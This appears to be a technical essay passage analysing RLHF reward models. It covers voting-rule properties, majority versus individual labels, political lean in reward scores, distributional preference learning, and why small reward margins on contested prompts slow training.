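The Borda result also assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently of the others, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. A neural network computes all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score usually changes others. The paper also notes that no reward that is linear in fixed features of the answers can implement the Borda count in general. Such a model can even rank two answers the wrong way round when every rater agrees on which is better. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit chooses one set of weights for all comparisons, so this can happen when the two answers differ mainly in a feature that matters little to the rest of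 the data. They cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends this failure beyond linear models.

Reward gaps also depend on the features the reward model uses. Dong, Yu and Poupart study reward models that turn each answer into a list of numbers, its features, and compute a score from that list. Two answers with the same list get the same score, however raters voted. A richer list lets the model tell more answers apart, but it can also expose loops like the A, B, C one above, which no set of scores can fit. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, total error was often lowest with a list of intermediate length. This matters for the argument about contested prompts because a small margin can arise when the reward model can't distinguish the answers, even if raters distinguish them easily.

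Finally, the proof requires both answers in a comparison to be drawn independently from the same distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines the Borda score with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. If developers choose correlated pairs, each answer is compared against a different mix of opponents, so the function f is no longer the same for every answer and the proof fails.

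This could easily happen on the immigration prompt. Suppose raters compare pro and con with a default answer thousands of times but almost never with each other. Pro beats the default 45% of the time and con beats it 35% of the time. The fitted scores put pro about 0.42 ahead of con, even if a direct vote between them would be an exact tie. Gölz and colleagues use a more extreme version of this imbalance to show that the fit may sacrifice accuracy on a rare pair, at a large cost in average benefit. (*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds, more reassuringly, that RLHF does nearly as well as possible by that measure when the comparisons match what the model produced before RLHF.)

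An even split between opposing stances doesn't guarantee a small reward margin between them when the dataset also includes other answers. A small margin is much more likely if the dataset contains many direct comparisons of those stances than if it mostly compares them with a noncommittal default.

### Average rank and average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm of ignoring how much people care with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else. Training on all the users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

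Suppose 80% of users are high-income, and seeing the grant information makes each of them 1 point worse off and each low-income user 20 points better off. Showing it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 points. Users still vote 80 to 20 against it, so the reward model scores it 1.39 below the alternative. Ignoring intensity can therefore produce a large reward gap in the wrong direction, as well as a small gap where preferences are strong.

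A second identity in the same paper explains why. An answer's Borda score is the average, over people, of its percentile among all the candidates when ranked by each person's own standards. If we averaged people's benefits instead, a student who gained 20 points would count 20 times as much as one who gained 1 point. In an average of percentiles, both students count the same if they rank the answer above the same number of candidates.

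When each person's benefits follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the percentile curve flattens at both ends, so very strong feelings get less weight than they would in an average of benefits. Siththaranjan and colleagues see both a drawback and an advantage in this. It hurts low-income students in the Pell Grant case, but giving strong feelings full weight could let whoever holds the most extreme views control the outcome.

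They also ran a small simulation in which each candidate answer is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer is worth a to everyone. From 0.8 up, it is worth 2a to half the people and nothing to the other half, so its average benefit is still a. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average benefit. An answer with a = 0.9 sits at the 90th percentile for the first half. For the second half, it ties for last with every other answer from 0.8 up, which counts as the 10th percentile. Its Borda score is the average of the two, 0.5. An answer with a = 0.4 gets the same score, because it sits at the 40th percentile for the first half and the 60th for the second.

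Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. These conditions may fairly describe small differences in taste, but they fit a contested prompt poorly, because someone who rates the pro answer unusually high will tend to rate the con answer unusually low.

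Even when the majority and the average agree on every pair, the answer with the highest average benefit can fail to get the highest score. In another of their examples, a polarizing answer gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the others 0. A mild answer gives 90% of people a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and a plain one gives everyone 2. The polarizing answer has by far the highest average benefit, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. The mild answer still gets the highest score, because 90% of people prefer it to the plain one.

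No algorithm can solve this in general from ordinary votes alone. To prove it, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations. Answer A is worth 0 to everyone in both. In the first population, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so B is better on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so A is better on average. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, so even unlimited votes from each would look identical. Any procedure that ranks the answers from votes must therefore give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

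Randomness in individual choices doesn't remove the problem. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets a large benefit from one answer and everyone else gets a small benefit from all the others. They size the groups so that votes split evenly between any two answers. If a person with the largest possible gap in benefit picks their favorite about 99% of the time, the minority's answer is around 2.5 times as valuable on average as any other. Vote shares measure the average of σ(gap), the probability that a person picks one answer over another given the gap in benefit between them. Because σ is curved, this doesn't determine the average gap. An even split on a contested prompt can therefore occur despite a large difference in average benefit, in either direction.

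### Majority-vote labels

Everything so far applies to reward models trained on individual votes. Many developers instead use majority-vote labels, which reverse some of the shrinkage because the majority vote of five people is more predictable than one person's vote.

Suppose 60% of the population prefers A. A panel of five random raters has a majority for A whenever at least three of them choose it, which happens 68% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such panels would learn a margin of 0.77, nearly twice the original 0.41. Larger panels increase it further:

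| Raters behind each label | Label favors A if 52% prefer it | Margin | Label favors A if 60% prefer it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.08 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 54% | 0.15 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 58% | 0.32 | 85% | 1.7 |
| 101 | 66% | 0.65 | 98% | 3.8 |

With majority labels, the margin grows without limit as panels grow for any preference above 50%, and stays at zero only for an exact tie. With panels of three to five raters, the usual size in datasets like MultiPref and HelpSteer2, majority labels would roughly double a small margin at most, so the immigration pair would still look contested. With a hundred raters per pair, a 60% preference would produce a larger margin than the code prompt's 95% preference does when developers keep individual votes.

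In the limit, fitting a reward model to majority labels implements the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, regardless of margin. In the five-voter example, the con answer wins both of its contests and moves back above the balanced one. In the 40/40/20 example, pro and con still tie, but the balanced answer's 60% wins now count the same as unanimous ones, so the reward for hedging becomes much larger.

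Xiao and colleagues recommend majority labels for this reason. They prove that the resulting reward model ranks an answer first whenever it beats every other answer in a majority vote, which fitting to individual votes does not guarantee. This helps a developer who wants the majority's favorite to win. But with majority labels, the second premise of the argument about uneven training pressure no longer holds, because a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one can produce equally large margins.

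The loss function can also produce the same behavior. An and colleagues designed a loss that approximates the Copeland rule while training on single votes. Its main term levels off once a margin is large, so the reward model gains little by becoming more confident about a pair it already ranks correctly. They added a penalty on large margins because otherwise the best margin would be infinite for any pair that isn't exactly tied, even one where the votes split 51 to 49.

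Xiao and colleagues also argue that much ordinary RLHF already works this way, because each comparison usually has at most one rater and so every pair in the data has a recorded win rate of either 0% or 100%. Fitting to single votes is then the same as fitting to majority labels, and their guarantee applies. But each majority is only one rater's vote, so the reward model may correctly identify an answer that wins every recorded vote even though another set of raters might have voted the other way.

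The Borda theorem assumes infinitely many votes on each pair, while this argument assumes only one. With one vote per pair and a score fitted separately to each answer, the comparison between immigration answers would look as settled as the one involving the broken program. If a reward model generalizes across similar pairs, opposing votes on immigration answers should largely cancel, leaving small reward gaps. If it memorizes individual votes, it can score every contested pair in its training data as though the raters had been unanimous.

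## Whether trained reward models really score contested prompts flat

Whether opposing votes cancel in practice depends on how a reward model scores pairs that were not in its training data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several raters judged each pair. For each dataset, they trained separate reward models from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's label as a separate example. They then scored 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

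They used the Bradley-Terry loss for both datasets. On HelpSteer2 they also tried regression, in which the reward model predicts the 1-to-5 score that raters gave each response. They also scored the MultiPref pairs with two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

In the table below, agreed preferences are pairs on which no rater rejected the majority's choice, and agreed ties are pairs that most raters called equal. The first five rows give the average probability the model assigns to the response it scores higher. The last three give the average gap between the two responses' scores.

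| Reward model | Tested on | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Skywork 27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
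| Nemotron 70B | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Regression, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

AUROC measures how well a number separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a contested pair, one where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, gets a smaller reward gap than a pair from the comparison group. Random guessing would give 0.5, and flat rewards on contested pairs would give a value well above that. All eight models fall below 0.5, some slightly and some clearly.

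The regression model trained on majority labels gave diverging pairs an average reward gap of 1.22. The gap was 1.34 on the subset where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat diverging pairs much like pairs raters agree on, even when training includes every label.

### What the gaps measure

That conclusion is a little too strong for the regression model. Its gap of 1.22 on diverging pairs is about halfway between its gaps on agreed ties and agreed preferences, so the gap was smaller when raters disagreed than when they agreed on a preference. The averages of 1.34 and 1.57 would also normally produce an AUROC above 0.5. The comparison group therefore probably includes ties and mild disagreements, which also have small gaps. The AUROC results show that a small gap is a poor sign that raters disagree strongly.

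Random error in the scores also inflates the gaps, because the measure always takes the response the model scores higher. The probabilities in the table therefore can't fall below 0.5. If a reward model's margins were pure noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the measure would average about 0.68. The majority-label models gave roughly the same value to agreed ties, where most raters saw no difference between the responses.

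Such noise still affects training, because the algorithm favors the higher-scoring answer whatever the reason. But noise should favor raising immigration on some prompts and cutting it on others, so it wouldn't move the model's overall stance far. To tell noise from a consistent lean, researchers would need to average a signed margin over many prompts, such as the pro-immigration answer's score minus the anti-immigration answer's score.

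A panel of four raters also can't reliably show whether a pair is contested. Suppose the share of people who prefer the more popular response is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across pairs, and a perfect reward model predicts that share exactly. Its predictions would average 84% on pairs where four random raters agreed and 69% on pairs where they disagreed, because many of the pairs they disagreed on would have a clear majority in the wider population. So we should expect scores to be noticeably flatter on pairs that divide a panel, but not flat on all of them.

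Training on all labels shrank the gaps. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67, which corresponds to a drop in margin from about 1.3 to 0.7. The regression gaps fell by more than half, while the Bradley-Terry gaps on HelpSteer2 fell less. But the gaps on agreed ties shrank by about the same proportion as those on agreed preferences. No rater had dissented on the agreed preferences, so dissent on other pairs must have lowered the reward model's confidence in them.

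Halving every reward has the same effect on the RLHF optimum as doubling the KL coefficient. It weakens training on the broken-program prompt as much as on the immigration prompt, so uniform shrinkage doesn't support the argument that training pressure is uneven.

The all-label models seem to have learned roughly how often raters disagree, but not on which prompts. On MultiPref, the all-label model's preferred response matched 65% of individual raters' choices, in line with its average confidence of 0.58 to 0.67 on the agreed pairs. Skywork's model also matched 65%, but with much higher confidence. The second premise requires a reward model to be less confident on contested prompts than on others, so accurate average confidence isn't enough to support it.

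Replacing human raters with a language model probably makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used prompt that asks a model to judge two responses. On the MultiPref dataset, the judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where raters disagreed, compared with 73% where they agreed on a winner and 43% where they agreed on a tie. When raters disagreed over a pair with one response that complied with a potentially harmful request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A reward model trained on these judgments would learn a one-sided preference on a question that divided people.

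### Political lean in reward models

A consistent political lean would be harder to explain as noise. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested for one in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, with instructions to keep each pair similar in style and length. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary human preference data, gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The gap was larger for the larger models, though the models also differed in training data and methods.

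The lean was strongest on climate change and animal rights, and it reversed on taxation. For immigration, adding the topic's regression coefficient of 0.167 to the overall coefficient of −0.516 gives the left-leaning statement an average advantage of about 0.35. That would be a 59% win probability if treated as a Bradley-Terry margin. The figure is rough because the immigration coefficient is imprecise and the three models' scores may be on different scales. Still, it suggests that a reward can be fairly flat on a contested topic and also lean in one direction across many prompts.

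In the same paper's second experiment, which bears more directly on where such a lean comes from, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: common misconceptions, claims about entities in Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. After they had removed the little political content they could find in the datasets, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

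No rater had voted on a political question in this data, so pooled political votes can't explain the result. The researchers checked whether word patterns could explain it, for instance if words like "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones. A simple model of three-word sequences reproduced the lean for the generated facts but not for the other three datasets, and the researchers did not settle on a cause. The lean was much smaller in these models than in the public ones, with an overall coefficient of −0.050, although the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

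In both experiments, the reward models score short statements rather than a chatbot's answers to a user. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's statements in a more appealing style, which a reward model could score higher.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with surveys of people's opinions. The sources included PRISM and OpinionQA, which contains 493 Pew Research survey questions and breaks down the answers for 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle scored every answer option with the reward model, then converted the scores into a distribution by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The alignment between this distribution and a group's answers runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

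Absolute alignment depended mostly on which reward model Elle used. For PRISM respondents as a whole, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Relative alignment was more stable, in that the same groups tended to rank highest across models. On OpinionQA, group rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

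The measure gives high scores to flat rewards as well as to agreement, so this result could still be consistent with a left lean. On Gallup's 2026 immigration question, the public is split almost evenly between "increase", "keep" and "decrease". A reward model that scored all three exactly equally would therefore have an alignment of about 0.98 with the public under Elle's measure for ordered answers, while one that put all its weight on "increase" would get about 0.51. Any group with evenly spread opinions will match a flat reward well, which may partly explain why groups with more extreme ideologies tended to rank poorly. Much of the difference in absolute alignment between models could also come from how widely each one spreads its scores.

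Under the objective described earlier, the size of a margin determines how far the odds between two answers move. A reward model that barely favors one stance and one that strongly favors it can therefore have very different effects, even if their rankings are identical. This contradicts Elle's claim that any two reward models with the same rankings would train a language model to the same outcome, which Elle gives as the reason relative rankings matter most.

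The public models in both papers date from around 2023, so they are weak evidence of how much current reward models lean. Some newer methods make political lean an adjustable setting. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score responses on a rubric, a list of separate criteria with adjustable weights. Its political test uses 2,000 questions on 25 topics, and the paper fine-tunes Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on responses selected with the reweighted rubric. With such a reward model, the gap between the scores of two stances depends partly on weights the developer chose, and disagreement among raters need not shrink it.

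### Why scores depart from the split

The simplest explanation for decisive scores is that majority labels hide dissent before training starts. But the all-label results suggest that restoring the dissent makes scores only somewhat less decisive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a similarly partial effect in classifiers that label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each post had three annotators. On posts where they disagreed only about whether the content was hateful or offensive, a classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong. Training on the annotators' vote shares lowered that to 0.65, with no significant change in accuracy.

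A third classifier learned a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged them. Its confidence on these errors fell to 0.50, but its accuracy on the disputed posts also fell, from about 60% to 55%. These results suggest that keeping individual votes isn't enough for a model to learn exactly where people disagree, though the classifiers are not reward models and an "error" here means disagreeing with the majority of three annotators.

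Reducing graded judgments to a winner and a loser may also contribute. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on how strongly raters prefer a response. These models made far fewer large-margin errors and were less confident on subtle or ambiguous pairs.

Small samples add noise even when every vote is counted. Near an even split, the standard error of a margin estimated from n independent votes is about 2/√n. With four votes it is 1, about twelve times the true margin of 0.08 on the immigration pair. Reducing the error to the size of that margin would take about 625 votes. A reward model can also use votes on similar pairs, but then its accuracy depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

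That similarity can also carry preferences from uncontested prompts to contested ones. In the kind of reward model that Dong and colleagues study, the best prediction for pairs that the features can't distinguish is their average win probability. Suppose a reward model's features capture length and tone but not stance, and the longer answer wins 70% of votes across all the pairs the features can't distinguish. The model will then give the longer immigration answer a margin of 0.85, even if raters would have split 52 to 48. So limited capacity can make a contested reward too decisive as well as too flat. If longer answers also tend to take one side, the model will tend to favor that side.

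A preference for caution or kindness could spread in the same way. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless overlap with left-leaning principles. If that is right, uncontroversial votes on harmlessness could tilt the reward on prompts about immigration. The argument is conceptual, and it doesn't easily explain the reversal on taxation.

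Pretraining is another possible source, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already associates some positions with well-written or accurate text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favor different values. The difference appeared again when the researchers controlled the source and amount of preference data, so raters' votes can't account for it. This is better evidence for pretraining than a comparison of public reward models with different training histories, but it doesn't show how much of any particular political lean comes from pretraining.

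### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

An ordinary reward model cannot represent the difference between an answer everyone finds mediocre and one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response.

In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. If raters prefer A to B, the loss for that comparison is

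−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random score for A exceeds an independent random score for B. Widening either curve moves this probability toward 50%. A second version, called categorical, divides the score range into fixed levels and predicts a probability for each.

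The model can't infer the spread of an answer's scores from a 50/50 vote on one pair, because equal means give a probability of 50% whatever the standard deviations are. It needs comparisons with other answers. Suppose B's scores center on 2 and C's on −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An answer centered on 0 with the same standard deviation would win 8% of comparisons with B and 92% with C. If its standard deviation were 10, it would win 42% with B and 58% with C. Winning about half the time against both a good answer and a bad one is therefore a sign of a wide distribution.

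Two opposed groups of raters can produce this pattern, but so can careless rating, and the method treats both as hidden context. It also assumes that the two scores in a comparison are independent, which fits opposing answers about immigration badly.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use an explained-variance measure:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²).

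Var(μ) is the variance of the mean scores across responses. The measure is close to 1 if most of the variation is between responses and lower if individual responses have wide score distributions. The researchers tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which standard the raters had used.

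| Training data | r², bell curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the added conflict without any labels for it. The two types of model give quite different values for the same data, so the values are useful mainly for comparing datasets using one type of model.

Developers can also use the spread to avoid disputed answers. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The categorical model did so 32% of the time when answers were ranked by their average scores. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores cut this to 13%, and the model judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts just as accurately. This worked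 because the harmful answers did well by one standard and badly by the other. The same rule would penalize any polarizing answer, including one that may well be right.

Zhang and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They allowed the two scores to be correlated, more strongly when more raters called the pair a tie, so the variance of the difference becomes s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_As_B, where ρ is the correlation. They also used the strength of each preference, counting a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the share of raters who chose it.

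Flagging pairs as contested when their predicted rewards had close means and large standard deviations raised AUROC on MultiPref to 0.615, from 0.458 for the majority-label Bradley-Terry model. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best single-score model. These gains of about 0.16 show that the text of a prompt and its responses contains some information about whether people will disagree, which ordinary reward models don't use. An AUROC of 0.615 still means that a strongly contested pair ranks below a comparison pair 38% of the time.

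The earlier loss did less well in their tests, with an AUROC of only 0.549 on MultiPref. The response it scored higher matched raters' choices just 53% of the time, which is near chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues had found no such drop in accuracy on Anthropic's data. How well the method works may therefore depend on the kind of hidden context or on details of training.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't distinguish two camps from one broad range of opinion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses distributions over discrete scores that can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its model predicts multiple peaks more often on examples where repeated human ratings disagree. Neither method flattens the reward by itself. RLHF needs one number for each response, and if developers use the mean, the spread has no effect on training.

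### A cleaner test

To test the second premise directly, researchers would need contested pairs with a known split. They could write two answers to each of 300 prompts, opposed in stance but matched in length, tone and structure, and collect 100 votes on each pair. The standard error of each margin would be about 0.2, small enough to tell an even split from a large majority. A tie option and some repeat votes would help distinguish opposed camps from indifferent raters. Existing datasets with several annotations per pair, such as the four that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses to compare vote shares with majority labels, would help with a pilot, but even ten votes on a pair leave a standard error of 0.6.

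The test set should also include consensus pairs and paraphrases. *Beyond the Binary* lists paraphrased responses as one of two situations in which users would disagree about which output is better. The score gap between paraphrases would show how much the reward model reacts to wording alone.

Researchers would then train several copies of each reward model with different random seeds and score unseen prompts. For each contested pair, the average signed margin across copies would show the systematic preference, and the variation between copies would show part of the noise. If the premise is right, the average margin should match the log odds of the votes. To check that the copies can learn a large margin when the votes justify one, the researchers could relabel the training votes so that one stance wins 80 to 20 and see whether its margin on new prompts rises toward 1.39, the log odds of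 that split.

Changing one part of the training at a time would help to separate the explanations:

| Change | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Use individual votes instead of majority labels | Contested margins shrink more than consensus margins, so hidden dissent was a cause |
| Collect more votes per training pair | Margins vary less between copies, so small samples were a cause |
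| Remove all contested comparisons | The lean remains, so it comes from uncontested votes or pretraining |
| Change the base model but keep the votes | The lean changes, so pretraining contributes |
| Use a larger reward model | Margins move closer to the true split, so capacity was a limit |

The researchers should also score answers sampled from the language model they plan to train. Two handwritten answers may have a large reward margin that never affects training, because the model almost never produces one of them. Sampled answers to an immigration prompt can also all take the same stance and still vary widely in reward, if the reward model strongly prefers some lengths or tones. Measuring how much of that variance comes from stance would show whether the reward is flat on the disagreement.

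## How small reward gaps weaken training, and where models' stances come from

The third premise is that if a reward model gives opposing answers to a contested prompt nearly equal scores, training will barely change how often the language model gives each answer. A short calculation supports this for the early steps of training, but not for a run that continues until the language model stops changing.

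### The gradient for two answers

Say the model responds to the immigration prompt with answer A with probability q, and with answer B the rest of the time. Write q = σ(z), where z is the log odds of A, a number that training can raise or lower freely. The expected reward is q · r(A) + (1 − q) · r(B). A small increase in z raises q by q(1 − q) times that increase, so the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is

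q(1 − q) · m,

where m is the reward margin. Gradient-based training changes z in proportion to this slope, so the slope measures the training pressure from this prompt. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the model gives both answers equally often. It shrinks toward zero as the model settles on one of them.

| Raters who prefer A | Margin | Reward variance at q = 0.5 | Pressure at q = 0.5 | Pressure at q = 0.99 |
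|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.0016 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Training pressure is proportional to the reward margin, while reward variance is proportional to the square of the margin. A prompt on which raters split 90/10 has about 29 times the reward variance of one on which they split 60/40, but only 5.4 times the training pressure. Comparing variances therefore exaggerates the difference in training pressure between the two prompts.

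The last column shows how much the pressure depends on the model's current behavior. Once the model fixes the broken program 99% of the time, that prompt exerts about as much pressure as a 52/48 immigration prompt on which the model's answers are evenly split. The formula is symmetric in q, so a stance that the model takes in 1% of its answers gets the same weak pressure as one it takes in 99%.

### From one prompt's gradient to training time

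A real model has billions of parameters and can give a vast number of answers. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a version of this result for that case. For any single prompt, the length of the expected-reward gradient is at most

6 · L · γ · s^(2/3).

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses, L is the response length in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If s is close to zero, the prompt contributes almost nothing to the update, even when the model's answers are far from the best available.

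The bound is an upper limit on the gradient's size, so a prompt with a large reward spread could still have a small gradient. If s falls to an eighth of its value, the bound falls only to a quarter, though in the two-answer case the gradient itself would fall to an eighth.

The paper extends the bound to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that limits how far each round of updates can move the model. It also explains why Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't make up for a prompt's small spread. Adam rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt that contributed little before rescaling still contributes little afterward.

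Razin, Zhou and colleagues measured reward spreads on seven text-generation datasets to see how often this happens, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no reward spread and low average reward. Reinforcement learning improved the answers to those prompts much less than SFT did. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output didn't solve the problem. Rewards for those prompts were flat because nearly all the model's answers were about equally poor. The experiments therefore support the link between reward spread and learning, but they don't involve disagreement among raters.

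A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues rule this out. They prove that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the RLHF objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the parameters stay near their starting values for a while. The time until expected reward rises by a given amount is then at least a constant times

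V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. Because of the exponent, cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. Going from 90/10 prompts to 60/40 prompts raises it about threefold, compared with 5.4-fold in the two-answer calculation. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and it holds with or without a KL penalty.

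In real training runs with noisy gradients, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models scaled to be comparable. They used a larger public reward model in place of human judgment to provide the "true" reward. One of the training rewards ranked every pair of answers exactly as the true reward did, but with much smaller gaps between them. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate reward models. Training on this perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones.

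After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, but the general pattern also appeared in tests with other language models of up to 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion.

Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't help much. When the true gradient is close to zero, an estimate from a few sampled answers is mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary runs that scaling the rewards didn't change the pattern.

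These results don't directly compare contested prompts with consensus prompts, because V is an average over the whole training set. If half the prompts are 60/40 and half are 90/10, V is about 0.62, and the theorem gives the same minimum time for both kinds. It doesn't rule out that answers to the contested prompts change just as fast as the others. The prompt-by-prompt claim depends on the 2023 bound, which covers only what a prompt's own rewards contribute to the update.

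### Speed and destination

Adding the KL penalty to the two-answer calculation changes the slope to

q(1 − q) · (m − β(z − z₀)),

where z₀ is the log odds of A before RLHF. At the first step z equals z₀, so the penalty has no effect. It grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and it cancels the reward when z = z₀ + m/β. The margin therefore affects both how fast the model changes and where it ends up, while β affects mainly where it ends up.

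This is the optimum described earlier, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives for any number of answers. From an even start with β = 1, the model again matches the raters, giving the favored answer 60% of the time on the 60/40 prompt and 90% of the time on the 90/10 prompt. With β = 0.1, most of the difference between the contested prompt and the consensus prompt disappears, because the model gives the favored answer 98% of the time on the first and nearly 100% on the second.

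Without a penalty, the favored answer's probability ends at 100% on all three prompts, but it gets there more slowly when the margin is smaller. By the time it has gone from 50% to 90% on the 90/10 prompt, it has reached 64% on the 60/40 prompt and 53% on the 52/48 prompt. Reaching 90% takes 5.4 times as many steps on the 60/40 prompt as on the 90/10 prompt, and about 27 times as many on the 52/48 prompt.

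Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it "preference collapse" when a minority's preference almost vanishes from the model's answers. Without a KL penalty, even a 51/49 split leads to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak, the optimal model tends to concentrate on a few answers.

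*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for tasks that have right answers but a grader that makes mistakes. In its mathematical model, the outcome depends on how often the grader accepts right answers minus how often it accepts wrong ones. If this difference is positive, however small, the trained model eventually gives only right answers, and grading errors merely slow this down. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted grades produced the same switch between outcomes at a difference of zero.

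Training on a 52/48 vote resembles training with a grader that is barely better than chance. The comparison is imperfect because the minority's votes on immigration aren't mistakes, and because the training method in that study divides rewards by their spread.

In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum. Razin and colleagues note that developers usually make only a few passes over the prompts, because long training against an imperfect reward model can eventually make answers worse. Differences in speed can therefore persist in the finished model, though a developer who trains for longer with a weaker penalty could get a much more one-sided model from the same votes.

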